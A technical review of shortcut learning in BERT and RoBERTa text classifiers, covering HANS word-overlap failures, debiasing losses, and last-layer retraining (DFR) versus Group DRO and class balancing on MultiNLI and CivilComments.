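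People find HANS harder than MultiNLI but do not make the errors that the heuristics predict. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% for crowdworkers on MultiNLI in an earlier study. The HANS crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

### BERT's scores and their spread

The first results for BERT came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) then repeated the training 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Every run used the same pretrained BERT and the same MultiNLI data, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

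| | First study | 100 runs: range | 100 runs: mean | 100 runs: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84% | 83.6–84.8% | 84% | below 1 |
| HANS, entailed: overlap | 95% | 93–98% | 96% | 1 |
| HANS, entailed: subsequence | 99% | 98–100% | 99% | below 1 |
| HANS, entailed: constituent | 98% | 96–100% | 99% | 1 |
| HANS, non-entailed: overlap | 16% | 5–55% | 28% | 12 |
| HANS, non-entailed: subsequence | 4% | 1–14% | 5% | 2 |
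| HANS, non-entailed: constituent | 16% | 3–24% | 13% | 4 |

In the first study, BERT and three older models answered "entailment" to nearly everything. The older models, which had trained only on MultiNLI, scored 11% or less on each non-entailed set. One of them ignores word order, so it cannot tell "the doctors visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctors."

Among the non-entailed overlap pairs, BERT got 39% right when the premise listed two people ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists") but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. A model that relied only on overlap would have scored 0% on both.

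On MultiNLI, the 100 BERT runs all scored within 1.2 points of one another, and two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. But on HANS, their accuracy on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%. A researcher who trained BERT once might have concluded that it ignores word order, or that it has largely learned to use it, depending on the run. They could not have predicted this variation from MultiNLI accuracy.

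McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many different solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one it reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They grouped the 100 networks by whether one could move between their weights without passing through a region of high loss. This produced essentially the same two groups as sorting the networks by their scores on the overlap pairs.

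The spread also makes it hard to compare training methods. With a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 10 points. A ten-point gain on the overlap pairs may therefore be due to chance.

All these results are for BERT, which was released in 2018, and they provide little evidence about current language models. BERT remains a common test case for methods that aim to remove shortcuts.

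### Training against a bias-only model

The usual remedy for the overlap shortcut requires a second, weaker model that can use little besides the shortcut. This *bias-only model* might receive only the share of overlapping words. Researchers then train the main model so that it learns little from examples the bias-only model already gets right, and they discard the bias-only model before testing.

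In a *product of experts*, the two models' probabilities for each label k are multiplied and rescaled to sum to one:

$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{p_b(k\mid x)\,p_m(k\mid x)}{\sum_j p_b(j\mid x)\,p_m(j\mid x)}$$

p_b comes from the bias-only model and p_m from the main model. The training loss is −log p̂(y|x), where y is the correct label.

Suppose there are only two labels and 90% of the pairs with full overlap are entailments, close to the true share in MultiNLI. The bias-only model learns to give such pairs a 0.9 probability of entailment. Suppose the main model still gives them 0.5. On an entailed pair, the normalized product of the two predictions gives the right label a probability of 0.9. The size of the loss gradient on the main model's score is one minus that probability, or 0.1. On a non-entailed pair, the right label gets only 0.1, so the gradient is 0.9 in the other direction. There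 are nine entailed pairs for every non-entailed one, so the gradients cancel, and the main model does not learn to predict entailment from overlap alone. Under standard training, each gradient would start at 0.5, and the more numerous entailed pairs would raise the model's own probability of entailment until it reached 0.9.

*Debiased focal loss* instead gives each training example a weight that depends only on the bias-only model:

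$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m$$

Here p_b and p_m are the two models' probabilities for the correct label of example i, and γ sets how strongly to discount easy examples. With γ = 0, the formula is the standard loss. In the example above, γ = 1 gives entailed pairs a weight of 0.1 and non-entailed pairs 0.9, which again balances the two groups. With γ = 2, the weights are 0.01 and 0.81, so the non-entailed pairs outweigh the entailed ones nine to one in total, and the main model would learn to treat overlap as a sign of *non*-entailment.

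Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019), proposed both losses for biases that a researcher can specify in advance, and reported a gain of 7.4 points on HANS. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), reached 67.9% on HANS and 83.0% on MultiNLI with a product of experts, but noticed high variance between runs. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) lists published HANS scores between 66% and 72% for methods that target a known bias. These scores may be too high, because that paper, like earlier work it follows, used HANS to choose among trained models.

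Overall scores can also hide a gain on one half of HANS that comes with a loss on the other. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT in a product of experts with TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, as the weak model. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 29.3% to 62.2%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose by only 3 points, and MultiNLI accuracy fell by about 4. Much of the improvement on non-entailed pairs came from answering "non-entailment" more often, rather than from telling the two kinds of pair apart.

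The worked example suggests that the remedy depends on the few training pairs that contradict the shortcut. Rajaee and colleagues tested this for another debiasing method. It continues training on about 66,000 MultiNLI pairs that a simple model, blind to word order, never learned or learned and then forgot. This raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to 55.9%. When they first removed the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, it still reached 50.3%. So most of the gain did not need direct counterexamples, and Rajaee and colleagues leave open what produced it. (The 782 exceed the 261 that McCoy and colleagues counted in the whole training set, presumably because the two teams matched words differently.)

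Debiasing also does not erase the cue from the encoder. Mendelson and Belinkov found in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) that debiasing can make the cue easier to extract from the model's vectors.

### Results from 2026

A bias-only model requires someone to specify the bias. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automates that step. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

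On MultiNLI, this process reduced 625 candidates to ten patterns. BERT relied on nine of them. RoBERTa, which has the same design but more pretraining, relied on six. Three of the ten patterns measure word overlap, and removing them lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. Some of that drop may not come from the shortcut, because rewriting a hypothesis in new words can also make the entailment harder to see. The strongest statistical cue was "always" or "every" in the premise combined with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, but neither model measurably relied on it. That test had only 27 rewritten pairs, so it could have missed a small effect.

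Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns as input to the bias-only model in a product of experts. The table gives accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations, for the smaller "base" version of each model.

| | BERT, standard | BERT, debiased | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed: overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8% | 54.3 ± 18.9% | 80.5 ± 5.5% | 88.4 ± 2.9% |
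| Non-entailed: subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2% | 15.3 ± 2.7% | 30.2 ± 6.7% | 36.4 ± 5.1% |
| Non-entailed: constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9% | 29.0 ± 1.9% | 40.7 ± 4.4% | 52.0 ± 4.4% |
| All of HANS | 52.4 ± 1.7% | 63.8 ± 4.1% | 74.5 ± 1.4% | 78.0 ± 1.1% |

BERT's accuracy on the overlap pairs rose by 45 points, with a standard error of about 12 points, so the gain is large but its exact size is uncertain. The overall scores imply that accuracy on entailed pairs fell only from about 99% to about 95% (the paper reports above 97%), so the gain did not come mainly from a general lean towards "non-entailment". RoBERTa's additional pretraining improved accuracy on the overlap pairs more than debiasing improved BERT's. Both models still fail on most non-entailed subsequence pairs.

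A HANS score is best compared with the baseline from the same paper, because baselines vary widely. After standard training, BERT averaged 5% on non-entailed pairs in this study, 12% in the first HANS paper, 15% over the 100 runs and 29% in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 29%, because even a run that matched the best of the 100 on every heuristic would have averaged only 31%. Training settings probably matter too. For instance, Ravuru and Srivastava updated the weights after every 1,024 examples, and Rajaee and colleagues after every 32.

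### Overlap or unfamiliar grammar?

Testing the same models on high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI itself can show whether the low scores reflect a shortcut or unfamiliar constructions. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) does this with development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise.

| | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | MultiNLI high overlap, entailed | MultiNLI high overlap, non-entailed |
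|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa-large was 3.5 points less accurate when there was no entailment than when there was. On HANS the gap was 43.7 points. Joshi and colleagues point out that changing a pair's label while keeping its overlap fixed requires changing something else. In HANS, this other change often introduces a construction that is rare in MultiNLI, such as a passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") or an adverb of probability ("Probably the artists saw the authors"). Part of the failure on HANS must therefore come from the model not having learned how these constructions affect the label.

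The scores for individual constructions are consistent with this. In the 100 BERT runs, accuracy on non-entailed passives never exceeded 4%, while accuracy on pairs with two people joined by "and" ranged from 12% to 72%. Word overlap is complete in both, so it cannot explain the difference alone.

But the comparison with MultiNLI is not quite fair, because most of its examples with "more than 80%" overlap have less than 100%, and one new word can reveal the answer. If the premise has two men in wheelchairs and the hypothesis has two women, a model needs only to compare "men" with "women". With full overlap, the model has no new word to use and has to work out how the same words fit together.

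Rajaee and colleagues separated the two cases. They trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI, the older dataset of the same kind, sorted by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise:

| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
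| 60–80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40–60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20–40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0%, under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs falls from 83.0% to 13.3% when every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. People wrote these sentences, and at least some have simple grammar. In one pair, a young lady hugs an old man in the premise, and a young man hugs an old man in the hypothesis. Results like this suggest that the shortcut affects predictions mainly when the hypothesis adds no new word.

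Mistaken labels may account for some of the drop. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI contains noise, especially in its rare groups, and some pairs labelled non-entailed despite full overlap may be mislabelled entailments. RoBERTa's scores give some reason to suspect this. In the same study, it got 48.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 17.6% of the non-entailed SNLI pairs with full overlap, even though the grammar in HANS is less familiar.

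All 100 BERT runs gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 development pairs. McCoy and colleagues found that some of these pairs have high word overlap without entailment. In one premise, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names. The overlap shortcut thus probably causes errors on ordinary test data too, but too few to noticeably affect average accuracy.

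### The opposite error at low overlap

The table also shows the opposite error. As overlap falls, the models become more accurate on non-entailed pairs and less accurate on entailed ones. When overlap is above zero but under 20%, BERT recognises only 55.5% of entailments. In one example from this range, the premise describes young people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis describes "youthful human beings" gathered around a flat surface for a card game. The models treat a lack of shared words as a sign of non-entailment, which Rajaee and colleagues call the *reverse word-overlap bias*. This bias affects a wider range of overlap than the shortcut that HANS tests, and HANS cannot detect it because all its pairs have full overlap.

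Fine-tuning seems to produce the preference for entailment at full overlap. When Rajaee and colleagues prompted BERT to judge HANS pairs without fine-tuning, it did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Training it on a few dozen examples was enough to tilt it strongly towards entailment. However, the untuned model was barely better than guessing, so it had little ability for a bias to distort.

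None of the three debiasing methods that Rajaee and colleagues tried, including the product of experts, improved accuracy much on entailments with low word overlap. These pairs may just be harder. To recognise the entailment in the poker example, a model has to know that poker is a card game and that a table is a flat surface, and giving such pairs more weight in training does not supply that knowledge. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the cause is this difficulty or a shortcut, because either would make a model miss entailments when few words match.

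## Does retraining the last layer make text classifiers robust?

The debiasing methods tried on HANS train the whole network. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) instead keeps the encoder from standard training and fits only a new last layer, using held-out data with equal-sized groups. DFR matched Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on the worst group, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and it comes close on CivilComments. It helps less on MultiNLI, and studies differ widely on how much less.

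### DFR on BERT

Kirichenko and colleagues trained BERT for five passes over each training set, then replaced its head. BERT's encoder passes the head a vector of 768 numbers. The smallest MultiNLI group in the validation data, entailments with a negation word, has 613 pairs, so a sample balanced across the six groups holds 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs, or almost five for every number in the vector. Waterbirds had about one example for every four numbers, so overfitting was a bigger danger there.

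On CivilComments, where the 16 groups overlap, Kirichenko and colleagues assigned each comment to the smallest group that contains it. Izmailov and colleagues used the four coarse groups instead. They trained BERT for ten epochs and fitted the new head in the same way.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, Kirichenko and colleagues | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 75% |
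| MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 85% |
| CivilComments, 16 groups, Kirichenko and colleagues | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 101% |
| CivilComments, 4 groups, Izmailov and colleagues | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 92% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. If A is worst-group accuracy, then

$$\text{share}=\frac{A_{\text{DFR}}-A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{Group DRO}}-A_{\text{standard}}}$$

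In the first row, DFR gains 8.8 of the 11.8 points (75%) that separate standard training from Group DRO. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it gains between 97% and 109% of the corresponding gap in the two papers.

The shares for MultiNLI are less precise than they look. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, the gap between standard training and Group DRO is only 6 points, so a Group DRO score one point higher would lower the share from 85% to 73%, and a score one point lower would raise it to 102%. The standard training score also had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. In accuracy rather than shares, DFR finished 3.0 points behind Group DRO in one paper and 0.9 behind in the other.

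### Why Group DRO is not a ceiling

Group DRO minimises the highest group loss on the *training* set, and how well that carries over to new text depends on the settings. Izmailov and colleagues point out that some researchers still treat it as an upper bound on worst-group accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues tried several settings and kept the ones with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On MultiNLI, Group DRO then scored 73.5% with the best checkpoint from the run and 70.1% at the end of training. Measured against the lower figure, DFR would have closed 196% of the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a published Group DRO score of 77.7% on the same benchmark.

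Group DRO also uses more group labels than DFR, so Spread Spurious Attribute (Nam and colleagues, 2022) is a fairer comparison. It uses the same labelled validation set as DFR to guess the groups of the training examples, then trains the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it reaches 76.6% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. With equal information, then, training the whole network scores about two points higher than DFR on MultiNLI and no higher on CivilComments.

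Training the whole network on group-balanced data works less well than DFR because balancing discards most of the training set. BERT trained this way on a random subset of MultiNLI reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%. The smallest training group has 1,521 pairs, so a balanced subset holds at most 9,126 of the roughly 206,000 available. DFR trains the encoder on all the pairs and uses balanced data only for the head.

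### The cost in average accuracy

In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.1%. Group DRO's average accuracy was 81.4%. Negation words occur in only 7% of the pairs, so a head that relies on them less loses little accuracy on the rest.

On CivilComments, average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%, below the 89% a classifier would get by labeling every comment harmless. But that classifier would miss every toxic comment, so the lower average does not make the new head useless. The new head is trained on equal-sized groups, so toxic comments are far more common in its training data than among comments in general. As a result, it flags more comments of every kind, including more harmless ones. A moderation service would have to decide whether catching more toxic comments is worth the extra false alarms.

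### The head needs text that the encoder has not seen

DFR works much less well if the balanced data come from the training set. With a head fitted to balanced training data, Kirichenko and colleagues got 71.5% on MultiNLI and only 58.0% on CivilComments, where standard training had scored 55.6%. They explain that the encoder has already adjusted to the rare training examples, so it gives them different vectors from new examples in the same groups, and a head fitted to those vectors does not transfer well to the new examples.

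They confirmed this by hiding the minority groups from the encoder and using them only to fit the head:

| Worst-group accuracy | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder saw all groups, original head | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Encoder saw all groups, head refitted on training data | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Encoder saw no minority groups, original head | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| Encoder saw no minority groups, head refitted on training data | 73.0% | 66.5% |

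On both benchmarks, the refitted head performed better with the encoder trained on less data. In the CivilComments experiment, every toxic training comment mentioned an identity and no harmless one did, so the model could learn to treat any mention as toxic. It scored 8.4% on the worst group, and a new head raised this to 66.5%. The encoder's output must have contained a good deal of information about toxicity besides the identity mention.

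On MultiNLI, the original head had nearly the same worst-group accuracy whether the model was trained with the minority groups (65.9%) or without them (66.0%), so those rare pairs evidently contributed almost nothing under standard training.

### A new head on Group DRO's encoder

On the image benchmarks, Group DRO lost nearly all of its lead over standard training once DFR had refitted the head of each network. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same test on text:

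| How the network was trained | MultiNLI, own head | MultiNLI, new head | CivilComments, own head | CivilComments, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.5% | 72.6% | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| Every group sampled equally often | 62.0% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| Group DRO, full training | 70.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 73.5% | 73.3% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

The four networks differ by up to 11.5 points on MultiNLI and 19.4 points on CivilComments with their own heads, but by at most 1.7 and 2.9 points with new ones. As with images, this suggests that Group DRO works mainly by giving the head better weights. Early stopping seems to work the same way. On CivilComments, the fully trained Group DRO network scored about ten points lower than the early checkpoint, and a new head recovered the loss. So the later training had made the head worse but left the useful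 information in the encoder.

One result in the table weakens the test. On CivilComments, the new head lowered the accuracy of the early-stopped Group DRO network from 80.4% to 77.3%. Both heads are linear and take the same vectors as input, so DFR missed a better head that already existed. A DFR score is therefore only a lower limit on the accuracy a linear head can reach with an encoder, and two encoders with equal DFR scores need not be equally good. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR may not find the best linear head. One reason, according to Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, is that equal group sizes do not always give the highest worst-group accuracy, although they often come close.

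The Group DRO scores on text also come without error bars. After DFR, two Group DRO checkpoints differ by 2.9 points on CivilComments, which is as large as the gap between any two training methods in the table. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for Group DRO's encoder, but not one of two or three points.

### Methods that also change the encoder

That Group DRO does not improve the encoder much does not mean that no method can. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, tried to do so directly. Their method, SCER, adds two terms to the Group DRO loss, which it computes as follows:

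1. Average the encoder's vectors within each group.
2. Subtract the averages of groups that have the same label but differ in the cue, such as contradictions with and without a negation word. The mean of these differences is the *spurious direction*, Δ_spur.
3. Subtract the averages of groups that share the cue but differ in the label. The mean of these differences is the *core direction*, Δ_core.
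4. Measure how strongly the head responds to each direction. For a class with head weights β, and with Σ as the covariance matrix of the vectors, the response to a direction Δ is

$$r(\Delta)=\frac{\beta^{\top}\Delta}{\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\,\beta}}$$

The numerator is the change in the class score when the vector moves by Δ, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that score over the data. With r averaged over the classes, the full loss is

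$$L=L_{\text{Group DRO}}+\lambda_{\text{spur}}\,r(\Delta_{\text{spur}})-\lambda_{\text{core}}\,r(\Delta_{\text{core}})$$

where the two λ values set the strength of each term. Park and colleagues derive these terms from a simplified case with two classes, in which each group's vectors follow a normal distribution with the same covariance and the minority groups are almost absent from training. The error on the worst group is then usually Φ(½r(Δ_spur) − ½r(Δ_core)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the response is 3 to the core direction and 1 to the spurious one, the error is Φ(−1), or 16%. Removing the spurious response lowers it to Φ(−1.5), or 7%. (The practical method fits this derivation only loosely, because it takes the absolute value of every coordinate of the differences, while the derivation keeps their signs.)

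For most comparisons, Park and colleagues used the set-up from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested 20 methods on 12 datasets. This set-up searches randomly over each method's settings and keeps the ones with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table includes two other methods that train the whole network. LISA mixes pairs of training examples from different groups, and ElRep (2025) penalises large values in the encoder's vectors.

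| | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst of 16 | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.8% | 80.9% | 63.7% | 85.4% |
| DFR | 68.5% | 81.7% | 69.6% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 76.0% | 81.1% | 70.6% | 81.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 80.3% | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| ElRep | 66.8% | 69.0% | 70.5% | 79.0% |
| SCER | 76.8% | 80.4% | 74.0% | 81.7% |

SCER beats DFR by 8.3 points on MultiNLI and 4.4 points on CivilComments. Park and colleagues also ran SCER in Izmailov and colleagues' set-up, where it scored 77.9% on MultiNLI and 82.9% on the four-group CivilComments. These scores are 5.3 and 4.1 points higher than DFR's in the same set-up, and also higher than those of early-stopped Group DRO.

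In the table, most of SCER's lead over DFR on MultiNLI comes from the Group DRO part of its loss. With both λ values at zero, SCER is the same as Group DRO, which scores 76.0%. SCER's new terms add 0.8 points, little more than the standard deviation between runs. On CivilComments they add 3.4 points, but LISA does nearly as well without them. ElRep, which also acts on the encoder's vectors, does no better than standard training on MultiNLI, and its score there varied widely (a standard deviation of 5.2 points).

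SCER's results also do not clearly show that the encoder needed to change. Training can reduce the classifier's response to the spurious direction by changing the encoder so that the groups lie closer together, or by changing the head so that it gives less weight to the direction that separates them. Training a DFR head on SCER's encoder, as Izmailov and colleagues did for Group DRO, would distinguish the two, but Park and colleagues do not report this test. They show that SCER's vectors cluster by bird and not by background on Waterbirds, but give no such evidence for text. Like Group DRO, SCER needs a group label for every training example.

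DFR's small gain on MultiNLI is a bigger problem for the method than SCER's lead in the table. DFR gains only 1.7 points there, which closes 18% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, compared with 75% and 85% in the two earlier papers. On CivilComments it still closes 86%. The standard-training scores on MultiNLI are similar in all three studies (65.9%, 67.5% and 66.8%), so the encoders are probably of similar quality. The difference may lie in how the researchers fitted the new head, but no one has isolated the cause.

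The ranking of the methods also changes in other settings. In one CivilComments comparison by Yang and colleagues, DFR scored 64.4%, standard training 63.2% and Group DRO 61.5%. Their benchmark varies how much group information each method gets, and Group DRO depends on it most.

Ravuru and Srivastava (August 2026) also compared DFR with SCER on MultiNLI. They balanced the data for DFR using the surface patterns their system found automatically, and gave SCER the usual negation labels. They also tested DFR-FT, a fine-tuned variant of DFR.

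| Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.1% | 71.3% |
| DFR, new head only | 37.9% | 70.9% |
| DFR-FT | 68.6% | 74.0% |
| SCER | 73.9% | 77.0% |

Here a new head did not help RoBERTa and made BERT much worse. This may be partly because the researchers made equal groups for each pattern separately and then pooled the examples. Pairs selected to balance word overlap can still contain the usual link between negation and contradiction, so the pool may not be balanced for any one cue. The worst group may also be very small, since the two BERT scores at the top of the column, 62.07% and 37.93% before rounding, match 18 and 11 correct answers out of 29.

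The automatic patterns worked better on CivilComments, where Ravuru and Srivastava matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with human labels for the identities.

### The missing experiment on HANS

No published experiment seems to retrain only the head of a text classifier and then test it on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava come closest, reporting a gain of up to 12.58 points on HANS, but several of the methods they compare change the encoder, so the gain cannot be attributed to retraining the head.

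MultiNLI would supply little data for such an experiment, because DFR needs held-out pairs with full word overlap but no entailment. At the rate that McCoy and colleagues found in the training set, the 82,462 validation pairs in the group benchmark would contain about 55 such pairs, and a head could get roughly half of those right just by spotting a missing negation. Researchers would probably have to write or generate new pairs to balance the data. If those pairs came from the HANS templates, a good score might only mean that the new head had learned the templates.

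## Why does last-layer retraining help, and how much of the gain is class balance?

DFR trains a new last layer on group-balanced data, in which the classes are also the same size. Balancing the classes can raise worst-group accuracy by itself, since a classifier trained on mostly harmless comments misses many toxic ones, whether or not they mention an identity. Class balance accounts for most of DFR's gain on CivilComments but none of it on MultiNLI, whose three labels are already about equally common.

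### Three changes a new head can make

Retraining the last layer can lower the weight on the spurious feature, raise the weight on core features, or shift the decision threshold (the score above which the model flags a comment). Any of these can raise worst-group accuracy, but shifting the threshold doesn't reduce the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

Suppose an encoder passes on two numbers for each comment. The first, t, reflects how toxic the wording is. It follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for toxic comments and −1 for harmless ones. The second, a, is 1 if the comment mentions an identity and 0 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a comment is toxic are 2t plus the log-odds of toxicity among all comments with the same a. In the CivilComments training set, those are −2.45 without an identity mention and −1.63 with one. The most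 accurate rule flags a comment when the total is above zero, which is roughly when

$$t+0.4\,a>1.2$$

The table changes this rule and gives the accuracy on each group:

| Change | Flag when | Harmless, no identity | Harmless, identity | Toxic, no identity | Toxic, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | t + 0.4a > 1.2 | 99% | 96% | 42% | 58% |
| Identity weight removed | t > 1.2 | 99% | 99% | 42% | 42% |
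| Weight on t doubled | 2t + 0.4a > 1.2 | 95% | 92% | 66% | 73% |
| Threshold lowered | t + 0.4a > 0.2 | 88% | 79% | 79% | 88% |
| Identity weight removed, threshold lowered further | t > 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Lowering the threshold raises worst-group accuracy from 42% to 79%, although the identity term keeps its full weight. The original rule wrongly flags 4% of harmless comments that mention an identity and 1% of those that don't. With the lower threshold, it wrongly flags 21% and 12%, so the identity term does more harm than before, widening the gap from 3 to 9 percentage points. Removing the identity weight without lowering the threshold makes the rule fairer to harmless comments but leaves worst-group accuracy at 42%.

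Class-balanced training would produce the threshold of 0.2. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.8 to 1, so balancing the classes adds log 7.8, or about 2, to the log-odds of toxicity. This lowers the threshold on t by about 1 and does not change the weight of 0.4. Balancing the groups also removes the identity weight, because an identity mention then no longer predicts the label. In this example, class balance provides 37 of the 42 points that group balance would gain.

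### Balancing the classes during full training

Izmailov and colleagues tried class balancing on the whole network by drawing training examples from each class equally often. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three runs:

| | CivilComments, 4 groups | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.0 ± 0.3% | 67.5 ± 1.1% |
| Balanced classes | 63.4 ± 0.9% | 68.0 ± 0.4% |
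| Balanced classes, early stopping | 78.9 ± 1.0% | – |
| Standard training, then DFR | 78.8 ± 0.5% | 72.6 ± 0.3% |
| Balanced classes, then DFR | 78.5 ± 0.4% | 72.2 ± 1.9% |
| Balanced classes, early stopping, then DFR | 76.9 ± 0.6% | – |

On CivilComments, class balancing with early stopping matches DFR, and adding DFR to it lowers the score by two points. But class balancing without early stopping gains only 2.4 points over standard training. Izmailov and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the 78.9% depends on group labels too, though only for picking a checkpoint.

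On MultiNLI, class balancing makes almost no difference because the largest class is only 0.4% bigger than the smallest, so DFR's 5.1-point gain must come from something else. Part of the gain could still come from a threshold shift, since a head that predicted "neutral" more readily would do better on the worst group, but class balancing would not cause that shift.

The group sizes explain why the two benchmarks differ. The table of CivilComments groups lists two groups of harmless comments, with 55% and 34% of the training set, and two groups of toxic comments, with 5% and 7%. Balancing the classes changes these shares to 31%, 19%, 21% and 29%, which are close to a quarter each. On MultiNLI, entailments with a negation word are still only 0.7% of the data after class balancing.

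### Why long training undoes class balancing

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied why the benefit of class balancing disappears. They trained BERT on CivilComments until the training loss was about 0.001 and compared three ways of balancing the classes:

- *Subsetting* discards harmless comments at random until the classes are equally large.
- *Upsampling* keeps all the comments but draws toxic ones more often.
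- *Upweighting* multiplies the loss on toxic comments by the ratio between the class sizes.

Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both upsampling and upweighting, and ended no higher than without class balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the network overfits the smallest group in the rarer class, since each comment in that group appears nearly eight times as often as a harmless one. Weights also lose most of their effect, as in Group DRO, once the network's loss on every example is close to zero.

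Subsetting avoids the repetition, but on CivilComments it discards more than three quarters of the training data. It can also lower worst-group accuracy when the larger class contains a small group. This happened on Waterbirds, where subsetting would cut the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. A mixture of the two methods, which discards some of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one, beat all three on CivilComments. The comparison does not cover MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced.

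These results help explain why retraining the head works on CivilComments. The encoder has not memorised the held-out comments, so their losses are not close to zero and class weights still have an effect.

### New heads without group labels

If most of the gain from last-layer retraining comes from class balance, a new head should not need group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested this in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* by fitting one head to class-balanced held-out data and another to group-balanced held-out data. They also proposed *selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), which adjusts the existing head on held-out examples where the final network and an early-stopped version of it disagree. These examples come disproportionately from the worst groups. SELF needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data.

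| Worst-group accuracy | CivilComments, 4 groups | MultiNLI | Use of group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced classes | 61.4 ± 0.7% | 69.2 ± 1.6% | none |
| New head, balanced classes | 80.4 ± 0.8% | 64.7 ± 1.1% | none |
| SELF | 79.1 ± 2.1% | 70.7 ± 2.5% | choosing settings |
| New head, balanced groups (DFR) | 81.8 ± 1.6% | 70.8 ± 0.8% | fitting the head, choosing settings |

On CivilComments, the class-balanced head gains 19.0 points over the class-balanced network, and DFR gains 20.4. Class balance on held-out data is therefore enough to get 93% of DFR's gain without group labels. The remaining 1.4 points are within the spread between runs.

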